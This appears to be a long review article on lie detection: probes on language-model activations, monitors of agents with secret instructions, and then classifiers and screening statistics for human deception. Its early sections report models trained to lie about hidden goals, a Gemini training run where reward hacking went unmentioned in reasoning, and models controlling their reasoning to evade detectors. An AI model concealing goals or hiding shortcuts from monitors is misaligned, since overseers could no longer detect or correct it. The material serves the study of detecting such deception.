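A simple game shows how a probe can end up reading the truth backwards. In Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and must tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite number. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true number and the number the model is supposed to give are always the same there, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe detects. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposites, and therefore

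AUROC for the true number + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

When the required answer is a lie, a probe that perfectly detects the required answer will have an AUROC of 0 as a truth probe. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 for playing the game until it lied to every rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies detected the truth with an AUROC of 0.006, compared with 1.000 for one trained on conversations with both allies and rivals. The model's activations still contained the true number, though the first probe's low score might have suggested that the model had learned to hide it.

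Testing a probe on additional honest conversations wouldn't have revealed the problem. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1, two probes were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, but when both were tested on the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.08 and the other 0.99.

The game is very artificial. The prompt states the secret number, so a probe may simply find a copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity caused other researchers' probes to fail. But the ambiguity is a reason not to treat a score below chance as evidence that a model has concealed what it knows. It is also a reason to include lies as well as honest answers in the training data, which again requires someone to have identified the lies.

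### Larger training sets and stronger probes

*Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a much larger attempt to train a general probe. The researchers collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the data include every combination of honest and dishonest first answers and replies to that question, so the probe can't treat "yes" as a sign of honesty. Some of the probes were small neural networks that combined activations from many tokens and six layers.

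The researchers tested these probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best judges that read the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When each detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret steps than a judge based on the language model Kimi K3. But the researchers withheld the agents' reasoning from the judges, in case future models' reasoning becomes uninformative, so the result doesn't show that probes beat judges that can read the reasoning.

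They also returned to Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, adding one new model. A probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own hidden goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight types of liar, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at maths. This looks like a large improvement on the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues' probes achieved, although the question sets differed.

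In this test, the researchers kept only lies that a reasoning monitor had flagged, even though the paper's title refers to "unverbalized" deception. They then removed the reasoning before applying the probe. This showed that a probe can work without the reasoning, but not that it catches lies the reasoning would not have revealed. Activations also had no clear advantage over the model's own output. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial, gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe.

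A different test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the answers and labelled them true or false, so a well-informed reader could evidently spot the falsehoods from the text. A probe would be most useful here to someone without such a reader.

The researchers trained the new model in the hidden-goal test to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% when free users asked the same question. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while it is dealing with a free user. An auditor who questions a model in the wrong setting could therefore find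 nothing, even with an excellent probe.

### How much can a judge tell from the answer alone?

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by language models in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. Teams could access the suspect model's internal workings in one track, but in the other they could only read its conversations and question it, with help from a small trusted model. EleutherAI, a research group, led both tracks for most of the month and ended with an AUROC of 0.945 in the first and 0.926 in the second. The contest's own probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64.

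EleutherAI's text-only method was largely fact-checking. The trusted model first answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then broke the reply into separate factual claims. It then judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite orders to cancel any bias toward the first option. For the other track, EleutherAI mainly added the suspect model's own assessment of the conversation, read from its output probabilities. It used a linear probe only when an agent had used tools and made no factual claims that the judge could check.

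This worked well partly because many of the lies were easy to check. One model, for example, said that Somalia was a delicious type of pasta. The method would be less useful for a lie about the model's own goals, which nobody can look up.

A judge can sometimes detect a lie even when the reply contains no information. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Three judges distinguished the false claims of ignorance from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge. Language models learn from similar texts, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too. Checking only whether a judge knew the answer gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

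After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider range of lies, and each scored significantly below chance on at least one collection.

The studies reach different verdicts largely because their detectors had different evidence to work with:

| Study | Lies tested | What the text-based judge could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Trained lies that the reasoning reveals | Reasoning and answer | Judge well ahead of probes |
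| *Telling FIBS* | Agents' secret tasks | Actions without reasoning | Best probes slightly ahead by AUROC |
| EleutherAI | Mostly checkable facts | Conversation and general knowledge | Text nearly matched text plus internal signals |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four kinds absent from the probes' training | No judge tested | Probes below chance on average |

No study in the table compares the strongest new probes with a judge that can read the model's reasoning, on lies that researchers confirmed by independent means.

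### When reasoning stops being informative

Reading a model's reasoning works because current models struggle to carry out a complicated deception without writing about it. Smith and colleagues warn that this may not last, because more capable models may need to write less, may learn to phrase their plans in ways a judge can't follow, or may reason in activations instead of words.

Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the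 reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and contributed to no released model, and taking a shortcut isn't the same as lying about it. But a judge that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of the penalized run and more than one in three at the end.

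Some models can also control their reasoning when asked to. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. Training a model against any detector, including a probe, can teach it to evade that detector instead of to be honest.

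## Can a language model's activations reveal what a person is hiding?

In one small experiment, philosophybear trained a classifier on a language model's activations, and it could often tell whether people meant what they said about someone they knew. It was right 74.8% of the time on single statements and 94.3% on an easier task with more information about the speaker. However, it seems to have detected liking and disliking rather than lying. The result comes from a blog post written partly as a political warning, and nobody has independently replicated it.

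### The Miami database

The transcripts came from the *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (Lloyd, Deska and colleagues, 2017). It contains videos of 80 speakers: 20 black women, 20 black men, 20 white women and 20 white men. Each speaker chose one person they liked and one they disliked, and made two statements about each:

| | Claims to like the person | Claims to dislike the person |
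|---|---|---|
| Someone the speaker likes | Truth | Lie |
| Someone the speaker dislikes | Lie | Truth |

This design rules out some shortcuts. Every speaker lies exactly half the time, so a classifier can't detect lies by recognising the speaker. Kind statements are false as often as unkind ones, so it can't succeed by labelling praise as honest.

People who watched the videos and guessed whether each statement was true were right 51.8% of the time. In *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) found that observers were less likely to believe speakers who seemed anxious, whether or not those speakers were telling the truth. The clips average about 36 seconds, and the speakers lied on instruction and had little at stake. The labels also depend on the speakers' own word, since nobody else can check whom they really like.

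Philosophybear used the database's real labels, but other researchers have used the wrong ones. *Voting-based Multimodal Automatic Deception Detection* (2023) treated the videos as unlabelled and counted a statement as truthful if it scored above 70% on a measure of how many observers believed it. A classifier trained this way learns to predict whom people believe, and in this database people believe liars almost as often as honest speakers.

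### From a transcript to a score

Philosophybear ran each transcript through Ministral-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from the French company Mistral. It is a base model, trained to predict the next word but not to answer questions. Philosophybear recorded its activations at the 17th layer, the middle one, and averaged them to get 4,096 numbers per transcript, without asking the model whether any statement was true.

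Activations might contain useful information about a writer's feelings because those feelings partly determine what the person writes. A model that tracks them should predict the next word better. Philosophybear chose the middle layer because earlier research suggested that models represent psychological states most richly there.

Philosophybear then trained two logistic regressions, one on claims to like someone and one on claims to dislike someone, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorisation. Both were tested on new speakers. A copying error made one speaker's claims to like someone unusable, which left 318 statements, and each regression had only about 140 to train on at a time. Philosophybear repeated the procedure with 21 random divisions of the speakers and reported the median result.

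### Three versions of the task

The classifier correctly labelled 238 of 318 single statements, or 74.8%. This was far better than the human observers, but almost the same as the 74.4% average that Loconte and colleagues estimated for software that judges people's words. The classifier wrongly labelled 40 of the 159 honest statements as lies, a false positive rate of 25%.

Philosophybear then made the task a forced choice, in which the classifier had to pick the lie from two claims by the same speaker, either both of liking or both of disliking. It chose correctly in 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%).

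The third version added the speaker's other two statements, with labels showing which was the lie. Suppose a speaker has made two claims to like someone, A and B, and the classifier has to say which is false. It already knows which of her claims to dislike someone is false. If activations had only two numbers, that lie might be at (1, 3) and the corresponding truth at (2, 1). Subtracting the truth from the lie gives a direction d = (−1, 2). If A − B is (2, −1), the method calculates

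projection = (A − B)·d / ‖d‖ = (−2 − 2) / √5 ≈ −1.79

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The negative result means that the step from B to A runs opposite to the step from truth to lie in her other pair. A second regression combines this number with the difference between the original scores for A and B. It learned to treat a negative projection as evidence that A is the lie, which turns out to be important for interpreting the experiment. With this extra information, the method was right about 149 of 158 pairs, or 94.3%.

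Philosophybear also tried two simpler methods. The first was to train a classifier on word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many transcripts. The second was to ask ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a much larger model than Ministral, to judge the pairs.

| Method | Single statements | Pairs | Pairs plus the speaker's other statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 74.8% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Word frequencies | 67.3% | 76.7% | 85.4% |
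| Prompted chatbot | not tested | 69.2% | not tested |

Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since word frequencies alone did well. But activations reduced errors by about 23% on single statements, 46% on pairs and 61% on pairs with the extra information.

The classifiers had learned from labelled statements in the same database, whereas the chatbot apparently had no examples to learn from, so its lower score doesn't show that it is worse at understanding people. Its 69.2% is still higher than Markowitz and Levine's tests might suggest, since an older chatbot in those tests usually judged people's descriptions of their friends to be honest.

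### How much of the rise comes from the easier format?

The 94.3% can't be compared directly with the 74.8%, because picking the lie from a pair is easier than judging one statement. A simple model gives an idea of how much easier. Suppose that scores for truths and lies follow bell curves of equal width, and that their averages are d widths (standard deviations) apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages,

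accuracy on single statements = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In a forced choice, the classifier is right whenever the lie scores higher than the truth. The difference between two independent scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2).

An accuracy of 74.8% on single statements implies that d is about 1.34, which gives 83% on pairs. The same formulas convert the other results:

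| Version of the task | Accuracy on single statements | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single statements | 74.8% (measured) | 83% (converted) |
| Pairs | 79% (converted) | 87.4% (measured) |
| Pairs plus other statements | 87% (converted) | 94.3% (measured) |

The easier format therefore accounts for about 8 of the 19.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest results. Comparing statements by the same speaker adds another 4 to 5 points, probably because it removes differences in how people talk. This gain could be due to chance, because with only 159 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 87.4% result runs from roughly 81% to 92%, which includes the 83% expected from the format alone. The speaker's other statements account for the remaining 7 points.

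These conversions depend on the assumption about bell curves. If the scores for lies are more spread out than those for truths, or the threshold is badly placed, the format could account for more or less of the rise. An AUROC for the single statements would avoid the problem, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curves, but philosophybear doesn't report one. The 87% in the table is only the 94.3% converted to another scale, and nobody has built a detector that judges single statements that accurately.

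Philosophybear argues that the paired task is realistic because investigators often have earlier statements by the same person and know whether they were true. But an investigator comparing a new statement with a known true one doesn't know whether the new one is a lie. Even if the new statement is true, the two scores will differ somewhat, so she has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

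Deciding whether a new statement is a lie by comparing it with a known truth is much harder than picking the lie from a pair. An accuracy of 87.4% on pairs means that the average gap between a speaker's lie and truth is about 1.15 times the standard deviation of such gaps, because Φ(1.15) is 87.4%. If the gaps between two truths vary by the same amount, and the investigator sets her threshold at half the average gap, she will be right about 72% of the time, or Φ(1.15/2), which is no better than judging the new statement by itself. A larger collection of known truths would give her a more stable baseline, but the experiment didn't test this.

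### Lying or liking?

A general lie detector trained on claims to like someone should also work on claims to dislike someone. Philosophybear's classifier did significantly worse than chance when tested this way.

Philosophybear's explanation is that the activations reflect how positive each statement is. From most to least positive, the four kinds of statement were honest claims of liking, false claims of liking, false claims of dislike and honest claims of dislike. A classifier trained on claims of liking learns to label the less positive ones as lies. Among claims of dislike, the less positive ones are honest, so the classifier labels honest claims as lies and false claims as honest. This also explains the negative projection in the third version of the task, because the step from truth to lie makes a claim of liking less positive but a claim of dislike more positive.

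Philosophybear describes the method as a detector of concealed feelings about people. Suppose a job applicant praises Priya, the manager who fired her, and claims to have resigned. The method might reveal that the applicant dislikes Priya, but not whether she resigned. Even if she dislikes Priya, she might sincerely believe that Priya was a good manager.

The method may not detect concealed feelings either. A person who pretends to like someone may find less to say in their favour, and the statement would be lukewarm whether the speaker secretly hates the person or doesn't care about them. The database contains no statements about people to whom the speaker was indifferent, so it can't show whether the method detects hidden dislike or only a lack of real affection.

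The classifier might also have learned to use the kind of person each speaker described. Every honest claim of liking is about someone the speaker likes, and every false one is about someone they dislike. If disliked people are more often former partners or roommates, and liked people are more often relatives or old friends, the word "roommate" would suggest a lie in a claim of liking and the truth in a claim of dislike. This shortcut would produce the same reversal, and even the same order from most to least positive, without the speakers' feelings affecting their language. A study could test for this by having all the speakers describe the same kind of person, such as a former manager.

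### Possible leakage in the third version

The third version has a related problem, which philosophybear acknowledges. Suppose a speaker falsely claims to dislike Bob, and the method is given the statement labelled as a lie. The label implies that the speaker likes Bob. If the method can recognise another statement as a claim to like Bob, it can infer that this claim is true without detecting whether the speaker is being honest.

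philosophybear tested whether a language model's activations could be used to match a speaker's statements about the same person. The test used four statements from each of 79 speakers, two about each of two people. Four statements can be split into two pairs in three ways, and only one is correct, so guessing would be right for about 26 speakers. Matching by activations was right for 21.

This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle the matter. If the matching relied on overall similarity, the two positive statements would usually be matched with each other, and so would the two negative ones, because their shared tone is so obvious. The test could then fail even if the activations contained some information about who was being described. The negative projection doesn't settle it either, because the lie about liking and the truth about disliking describe the same person, so recognising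 that person would produce the projection just as hidden feelings would. A better experiment would take the labelled statements from descriptions of different people.

Philosophybear considers the 94.3% provisional for this reason. The 95% confidence interval of 89.5% to 97.4% covers only chance variation in the sample, not any error caused by leakage.

### How reliable is the main result?

The results for single statements and ordinary pairs don't have this leakage problem. However, Philosophybear rescaled the activations using the whole dataset, including the test statements, which slightly breaches the separation between training and testing. Correcting this changed the single-statement result from 238 to 236 and left the result for pairs the same.

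The sample is still small. Repeating the analysis with 21 divisions of the same speakers reduces the influence of an unlucky division, but it doesn't add speakers. Philosophybear thinks more data would improve the classifier. This is plausible with so few examples and so many weights, but more data could also show that the first result was lucky.

Miah and colleagues had tested other software on the same database and got lower scores. Their best result was 67.9%, from a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small older language model that read the transcripts. The best software using only the speakers' voices was right 62% of the time, and the best using only the video was right 55% of the time. The words therefore seem to be the most informative part of these recordings.

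The gap between 67.9% and 74.8% is only about 22 statements. Part of it may arise because philosophybear trained separate classifiers for claims of liking and disliking. Miah and colleagues trained one classifier on everything, so it had to learn that the same cue has opposite meanings in the two kinds of claim. If so, separate classifiers are a real advantage of philosophybear's method, but they require knowing whether the speaker is claiming to like or dislike something.

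Philosophybear points out that the database may also be unusually easy for software because everyone talks about the same subject, which reduces irrelevant variation. On Loconte and Kleinberg's accounts of real events with false details, the same word-frequency method was right only 55% of the time. Philosophybear doesn't report how the activation method did on those accounts, and considered all the other datasets too flawed to use. The activation method therefore has no published result on any other kind of lie.

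The experiment can't show whether the method works equally well for different groups. In the forced choice, the classifier judged 74 of 80 pairs from women correctly and 65 of 79 from men. For white speakers it judged 73 of 79 pairs correctly, and for black speakers 66 of 80. Each difference is about 10 percentage points and not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 20 points.

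When given single statements, the classifier labelled honest ones as lies at similar rates for black speakers (21 of 80) and white speakers (19 of 79), and for women (19 of 80) and men (21 of 79). These samples are too small to rule out a substantial bias.

### Inferring traits from conversations

Researchers have used probes to read other personal information from a model's activations, usually information people had left out rather than tried to hide. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues reported that probes on a Llama 2 chatbot could identify a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy.

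These figures are less impressive than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of characters, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. The "users" were language models playing people with particular traits, and they put obvious clues in what they wrote. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on those written by another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, because it had partly learned the first model's writing style.

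Garg recommends comparing every probe with predictions from simple features of the text. Activations can't contain more information about a person than the text that produced them, but they may put it in a form that a simple classifier can use. Philosophybear's experiment does better on this comparison than the probes for user traits, because activations clearly outperformed word frequencies.

Probes detect much less about people from real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from two models processing people's conversations with chatbots. One collection contained 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and the other 26,521 conversations from India and the United States. Like philosophybear, they kept each participant's conversations together when dividing the data.

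The probes usually beat simple guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. On the larger collection, the probes for Google's Gemma 3 generally had an F1 score below 0.3. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines what share of a group's members a classifier finds with what share of its guesses for that group are right. The researchers also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits from conversations in the smaller collection. Only its guesses for gender and English proficiency were better than always naming the largest group.

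These results concern one conversation at a time, but models can infer more from several texts by the same person. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether people on two discussion websites were Republicans or Democrats. They gave it no labelled examples and only posts about subjects other than politics. Each Reddit text combined a user's comments from one forum. GPT-4o's F1 score on Reddit was 0.606 for single texts and 0.799 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses for each user. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

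The combined score for all non-political subjects was lower on the other site, Debate.org, at 0.685, although posts about religion alone gave 0.742. Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users indirectly, by selecting those whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. These users may be easier to classify than less active supporters.

GPT-4o was more confident in guessing a writer's party when the text contained politically charged words, including cultural references such as Tesla and Taylor Swift. Such guesses rely on what is typical of a group, so they are likely to be wrong about people whose tastes are unusual for their party. Guessing a writer's party also differs from detecting a lie, because someone who writes about electric cars without mentioning politics isn't necessarily concealing how they vote, and may not try to avoid giving clues.

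Even a small part of a model's internal state can carry personal information. Some models keep a running summary of the text they have processed, called a recurrent state. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), researchers sampled 8,192 numbers from this state in a Qwen model, less than 0.2% of the total. They trained a classifier to estimate the ages of 300 writers from these numbers alone. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. A company that deletes its users' messages but keeps the model's internal state could therefore still hold personal information about them. The writers were synthetic, so real people's ages may be harder to recover.

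### Personality from speech and writing

Personality studies have reached different conclusions about how much models can infer from what people say. In *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026, researchers asked chatbots to rate people's personalities from video diaries and spontaneous streams of thought. The ratings agreed with people's own questionnaire answers about as well as ratings by others who know them usually do, or better. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the chatbots' ratings also predicted people's stress levels and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

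*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from interviews with 518 adults. Each person spoke for about 15 minutes about topics such as their daily activities and difficult experiences. The researchers tried prompting GPT-4.1 Mini, fine-tuning two other models, and fitting regressions to embeddings of the interviews. No method's predictions had a correlation above 0.26 with people's questionnaire scores, so they accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in those scores.

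The two studies used different texts and models, so it is unclear why their results differ. A stream of thought may reveal more than answers to an interviewer's questions. Zhu and colleagues also measured personality with a very short questionnaire, whose imprecision would lower the correlation even if a model judged people well.

Training may help in some settings. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring people's answers to open-ended questions. Scores from fine-tuned models agreed best with people's self-ratings, and scores from models prompted without training examples agreed least. Philosophybear found a similar gap between a trained classifier and a prompted chatbot. But the people in these personality studies were not told to hide anything, and job applicants have a reason to overstate how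 conscientious they are.

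## How many honest people would be accused?

The number of honest people accused depends largely on how many of the people tested are lying, and a detector's accuracy doesn't measure that. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. If an employer ran the same detector on applicants who were nearly all honest, most of the people it flagged would be honest.

### Most of those flagged may be honest

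Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and 50 of them lie about why they left their last one. The employer uses a detector that correctly classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest people. That accuracy is close to the average for software that analyses wording, and to philosophybear's result for activations on single statements.

| | Flagged as lying | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 liars | 38 | 12 |
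| 950 honest applicants | 238 | 712 |

Only about 14% of the flagged applicants lied. This share is the detector's positive predictive value, and it follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds that a flagged person lied = odds before the test × (share of lies caught / false positive rate)

Before the test, the odds that a person is lying are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The detector flags 75% of liars and 25% of honest people, so a flag triples the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

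A flag is therefore useful for deciding whom to check. An employer who phoned the previous employers of only the flagged applicants would catch 38 of the 50 liars with about 275 calls instead of 1,000. But an employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away about six honest people for every liar.

Many detectors identify lies more accurately than truths, or the reverse. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to judge short statements about people's weekend plans. It correctly identified 80.78% of lies but only 52.94% of truths. Among the 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 40 liars and 447 honest people, so only 8% of those flagged would have lied.

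The result changes greatly with the base rate, the share of applicants who lie:

| Base rate | Share of flagged who lied, 75% detector | Share of flagged who lied, von Schenk classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 20% | 43% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% |
| 5% | 14% | 8% |
| 1% | 3% | 2% |

An employer rarely knows the base rate of lying, which varies with the question. More applicants probably exaggerate their past duties than invent a degree, so the same detector could be tolerable for questions about duties but useless for questions about degrees.

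The employer could also raise the threshold. If the detector's scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, the results for the 1,000 applicants would be:

| Honest applicants flagged | Liars flagged | Share of flagged who lied |
|---|---|---|
| 238 (25%) | 38 | 14% |
| 48 (5%) | 19 | 29% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 46% |

Even at the strictest of these thresholds, slightly more than half of the people flagged would be honest, and 42 of the 50 liars would not be flagged.

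This calculation needs a false positive rate, which a forced-choice score doesn't provide. Philosophybear's best method picked the lie from a pair of statements 94.3% of the time. Because it always labels one statement in a pair a lie, it would flag all 1,000 applicants, whether or not they lied. Using 94.3% as the accuracy for both liars and honest applicants would wrongly suggest that 47% of those flagged had lied.

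### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council used a similar calculation in 2003 to assess polygraph screening for national security. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, with a polygraph that had an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered better than real screening could achieve.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Other employees who fail | Spies who pass |
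|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare honest employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first threshold, only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the second, far fewer loyal employees fail, but most of the spies pass.

The same test would be much more useful in a criminal investigation, so a polygraph that helps detectives may still be a poor way to screen staff. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The committee calculated that the test flags about 1,000 times as many innocent people for each guilty one when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when half are.

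Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. With the more lenient threshold, 9,959 employees pass and eight of them are spies, so passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. The National Research Council found that many officials believed passing cleared a person of suspicion, and warned that agencies might relax their other precautions as a result. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for 15 years, and the Council's committee thought that three polygraph tests in that time would probably not have exposed him before he did serious damage.

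Innocent people who fail can be seriously harmed. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The committee advised agencies to treat a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often treat imperfect screening tests this way, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test. The committee noted that there is no such test to follow a polygraph. A claim about a past job, however, can be checked with the employer.

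Another option is to test fewer people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. This reduces the number of false accusations, but an honest employee who is still tested is no less likely to fail.

Estimates of how many people false accusations have harmed are rough, because an accurate count requires knowing which of the people who failed a test were telling the truth. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that 400,000 American workers a year suffered after wrongly failing polygraphs, before Congress restricted the tests in 1988.

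### What happens when tests are repeated?

An applicant might take one test, but software could check every message an employee writes. Suppose it wrongly flags only 1% of honest messages. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest employee gets at least one flag in 100 messages is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

Errors on one person's messages are unlikely to be independent. If the software reacts to someone's usual style, it will flag that person repeatedly. In the most extreme case, it would flag every message from 1% of honest employees, making them look like habitual liars, and none from the rest. The average false positive rate would still be 1%.

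In a less extreme and more realistic example, one honest employee in ten has a style that triggers a false alarm in 5.5% of messages, while the rate for the others is 0.5%. The average false alarm rate is again 1%. About 45% of honest employees would get at least one flag in 100 messages, fewer than the 63% under independence, but the tenth with that style would receive more than half of all the false alarms.

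The employer might try to solve this by investigating only people with at least four flags in 100 messages. This would work well if errors were independent, because fewer than 2% of honest employees would reach four. In the second example, about 8% would, including four-fifths of the people with the unlucky style. Checking more messages helps to cancel random errors, but it makes consistent errors look more convincing. To judge a monitoring tool, the employer would therefore need to know how false alarms are distributed among honest people, as well as the average false positive rate.

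### What people do with a machine's verdict

So far the calculations assume that the employer accepts every verdict. In practice, a person might decide whether to act on it.

von Schenk and colleagues tested how people use such verdicts. They collected 1,536 statements about weekend plans, half true and half false, and trained their classifier on them. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, for a bonus of 50 pence if they were right. If they called it a lie, its author lost the chance of a £2 bonus. All the judges knew that half of the statements were lies.

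Without the classifier, people called 19% of statements lies. This rose to 30% when they always saw its verdict, and to 32% when they could buy the verdict for five pence, which slightly under a third did. When the classifier judged a statement to be a lie, people who had bought the verdict also called it a lie 85% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were shown the verdict without asking for it.

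The verdict itself seems to account for most of the buyers' accusations. To check whether buyers were already more suspicious, the researchers let another group request the verdict but then withheld it. People who requested it accused 28% of authors, and people who didn't request it accused 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The accusation rates don't show how many of the accused were honest, but the published accuracy figures imply the following:

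| | Honest statements called lies | Lies called lies |
|---|---|---|
| People without the classifier | 23% | 16% |
| People always shown the verdict | 24% | 37% |
| People who could buy the verdict | 31% | 33% |
| Classifier alone | 47% | 81% |

Showing everyone the lie detector's verdict more than doubled the share of lies that people caught and hardly changed how often they accused honest authors. Offering the verdict for sale led people to accuse both liars and honest authors more often, and the group offered it was right only 51% of the time. An employer who has paid for a lie detector is arguably more like the buyers than like the people who saw a verdict they hadn't requested. But the experiment involved strangers and small sums, and a manager who could face a complaint or lawsuit might be more careful.

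Human review is often proposed as a safeguard. The table suggests that it can protect honest people, since all three groups of people accused far fewer of them than the classifier did. However, reviewers may protect liars even more. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, had people review a classifier's scores for statements about plans for the coming week. Some reviewers could overrule the score completely, and others could move it by no more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. The last two columns below apply their results to the 1,000 applicants:

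| Who decides | Lies caught | Truths cleared | Liars flagged (of 50) | Honest people flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 60% | 38 | 380 |
| Person free to overrule it | 25% | 76% | 13 | 228 |
| Person limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 30 | 247 |
| Person without the classifier | 24% | 78% | 12 | 209 |

Reviewers who were free to overrule the classifier cleared 152 of the honest applicants it had flagged, but also two-thirds of the liars it had caught. Their overall accuracy was 51%, almost the same as that of people who never saw the classifier's score, compared with 69% for the classifier alone. About 5% of the people the reviewers flagged would have lied, the same share as if they had picked applicants at random.

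The reviewers limited to 10 points had an accuracy of 67%. They caught fewer liars than the classifier and flagged fewer honest people, much as if the employer had raised the threshold. People were no better than the classifier even on the statements where its predictions were least certain. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice implausible details, such as a visitor planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station.

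Reviewers might defer more to a classifier they knew to be accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave 373 people simulated verdicts from a system that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. People followed the more accurate system more closely, but their judgments still reduced the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.76. With the less accurate system, the AUROC went from 0.54 to 0.57, which was not a significant change. People departed furthest from the system's verdicts when it was very confident that a statement was a lie.

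The reviewers in these experiments could only reread a statement. A reviewer who also phoned a former employer, asked a follow-up question or looked at a document would have new evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same results. The experiments suggest that having a manager reread the answer and approve the verdict is a weak safeguard. It may spare some honest applicants, but it doesn't make those who remain under suspicion more likely to be liars.

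### Who can avoid detection?

The calculations also assume that liars do nothing to avoid detection. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting a statement could change how a classifier labelled it. The classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on true and invented accounts of personal events, had an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.86.

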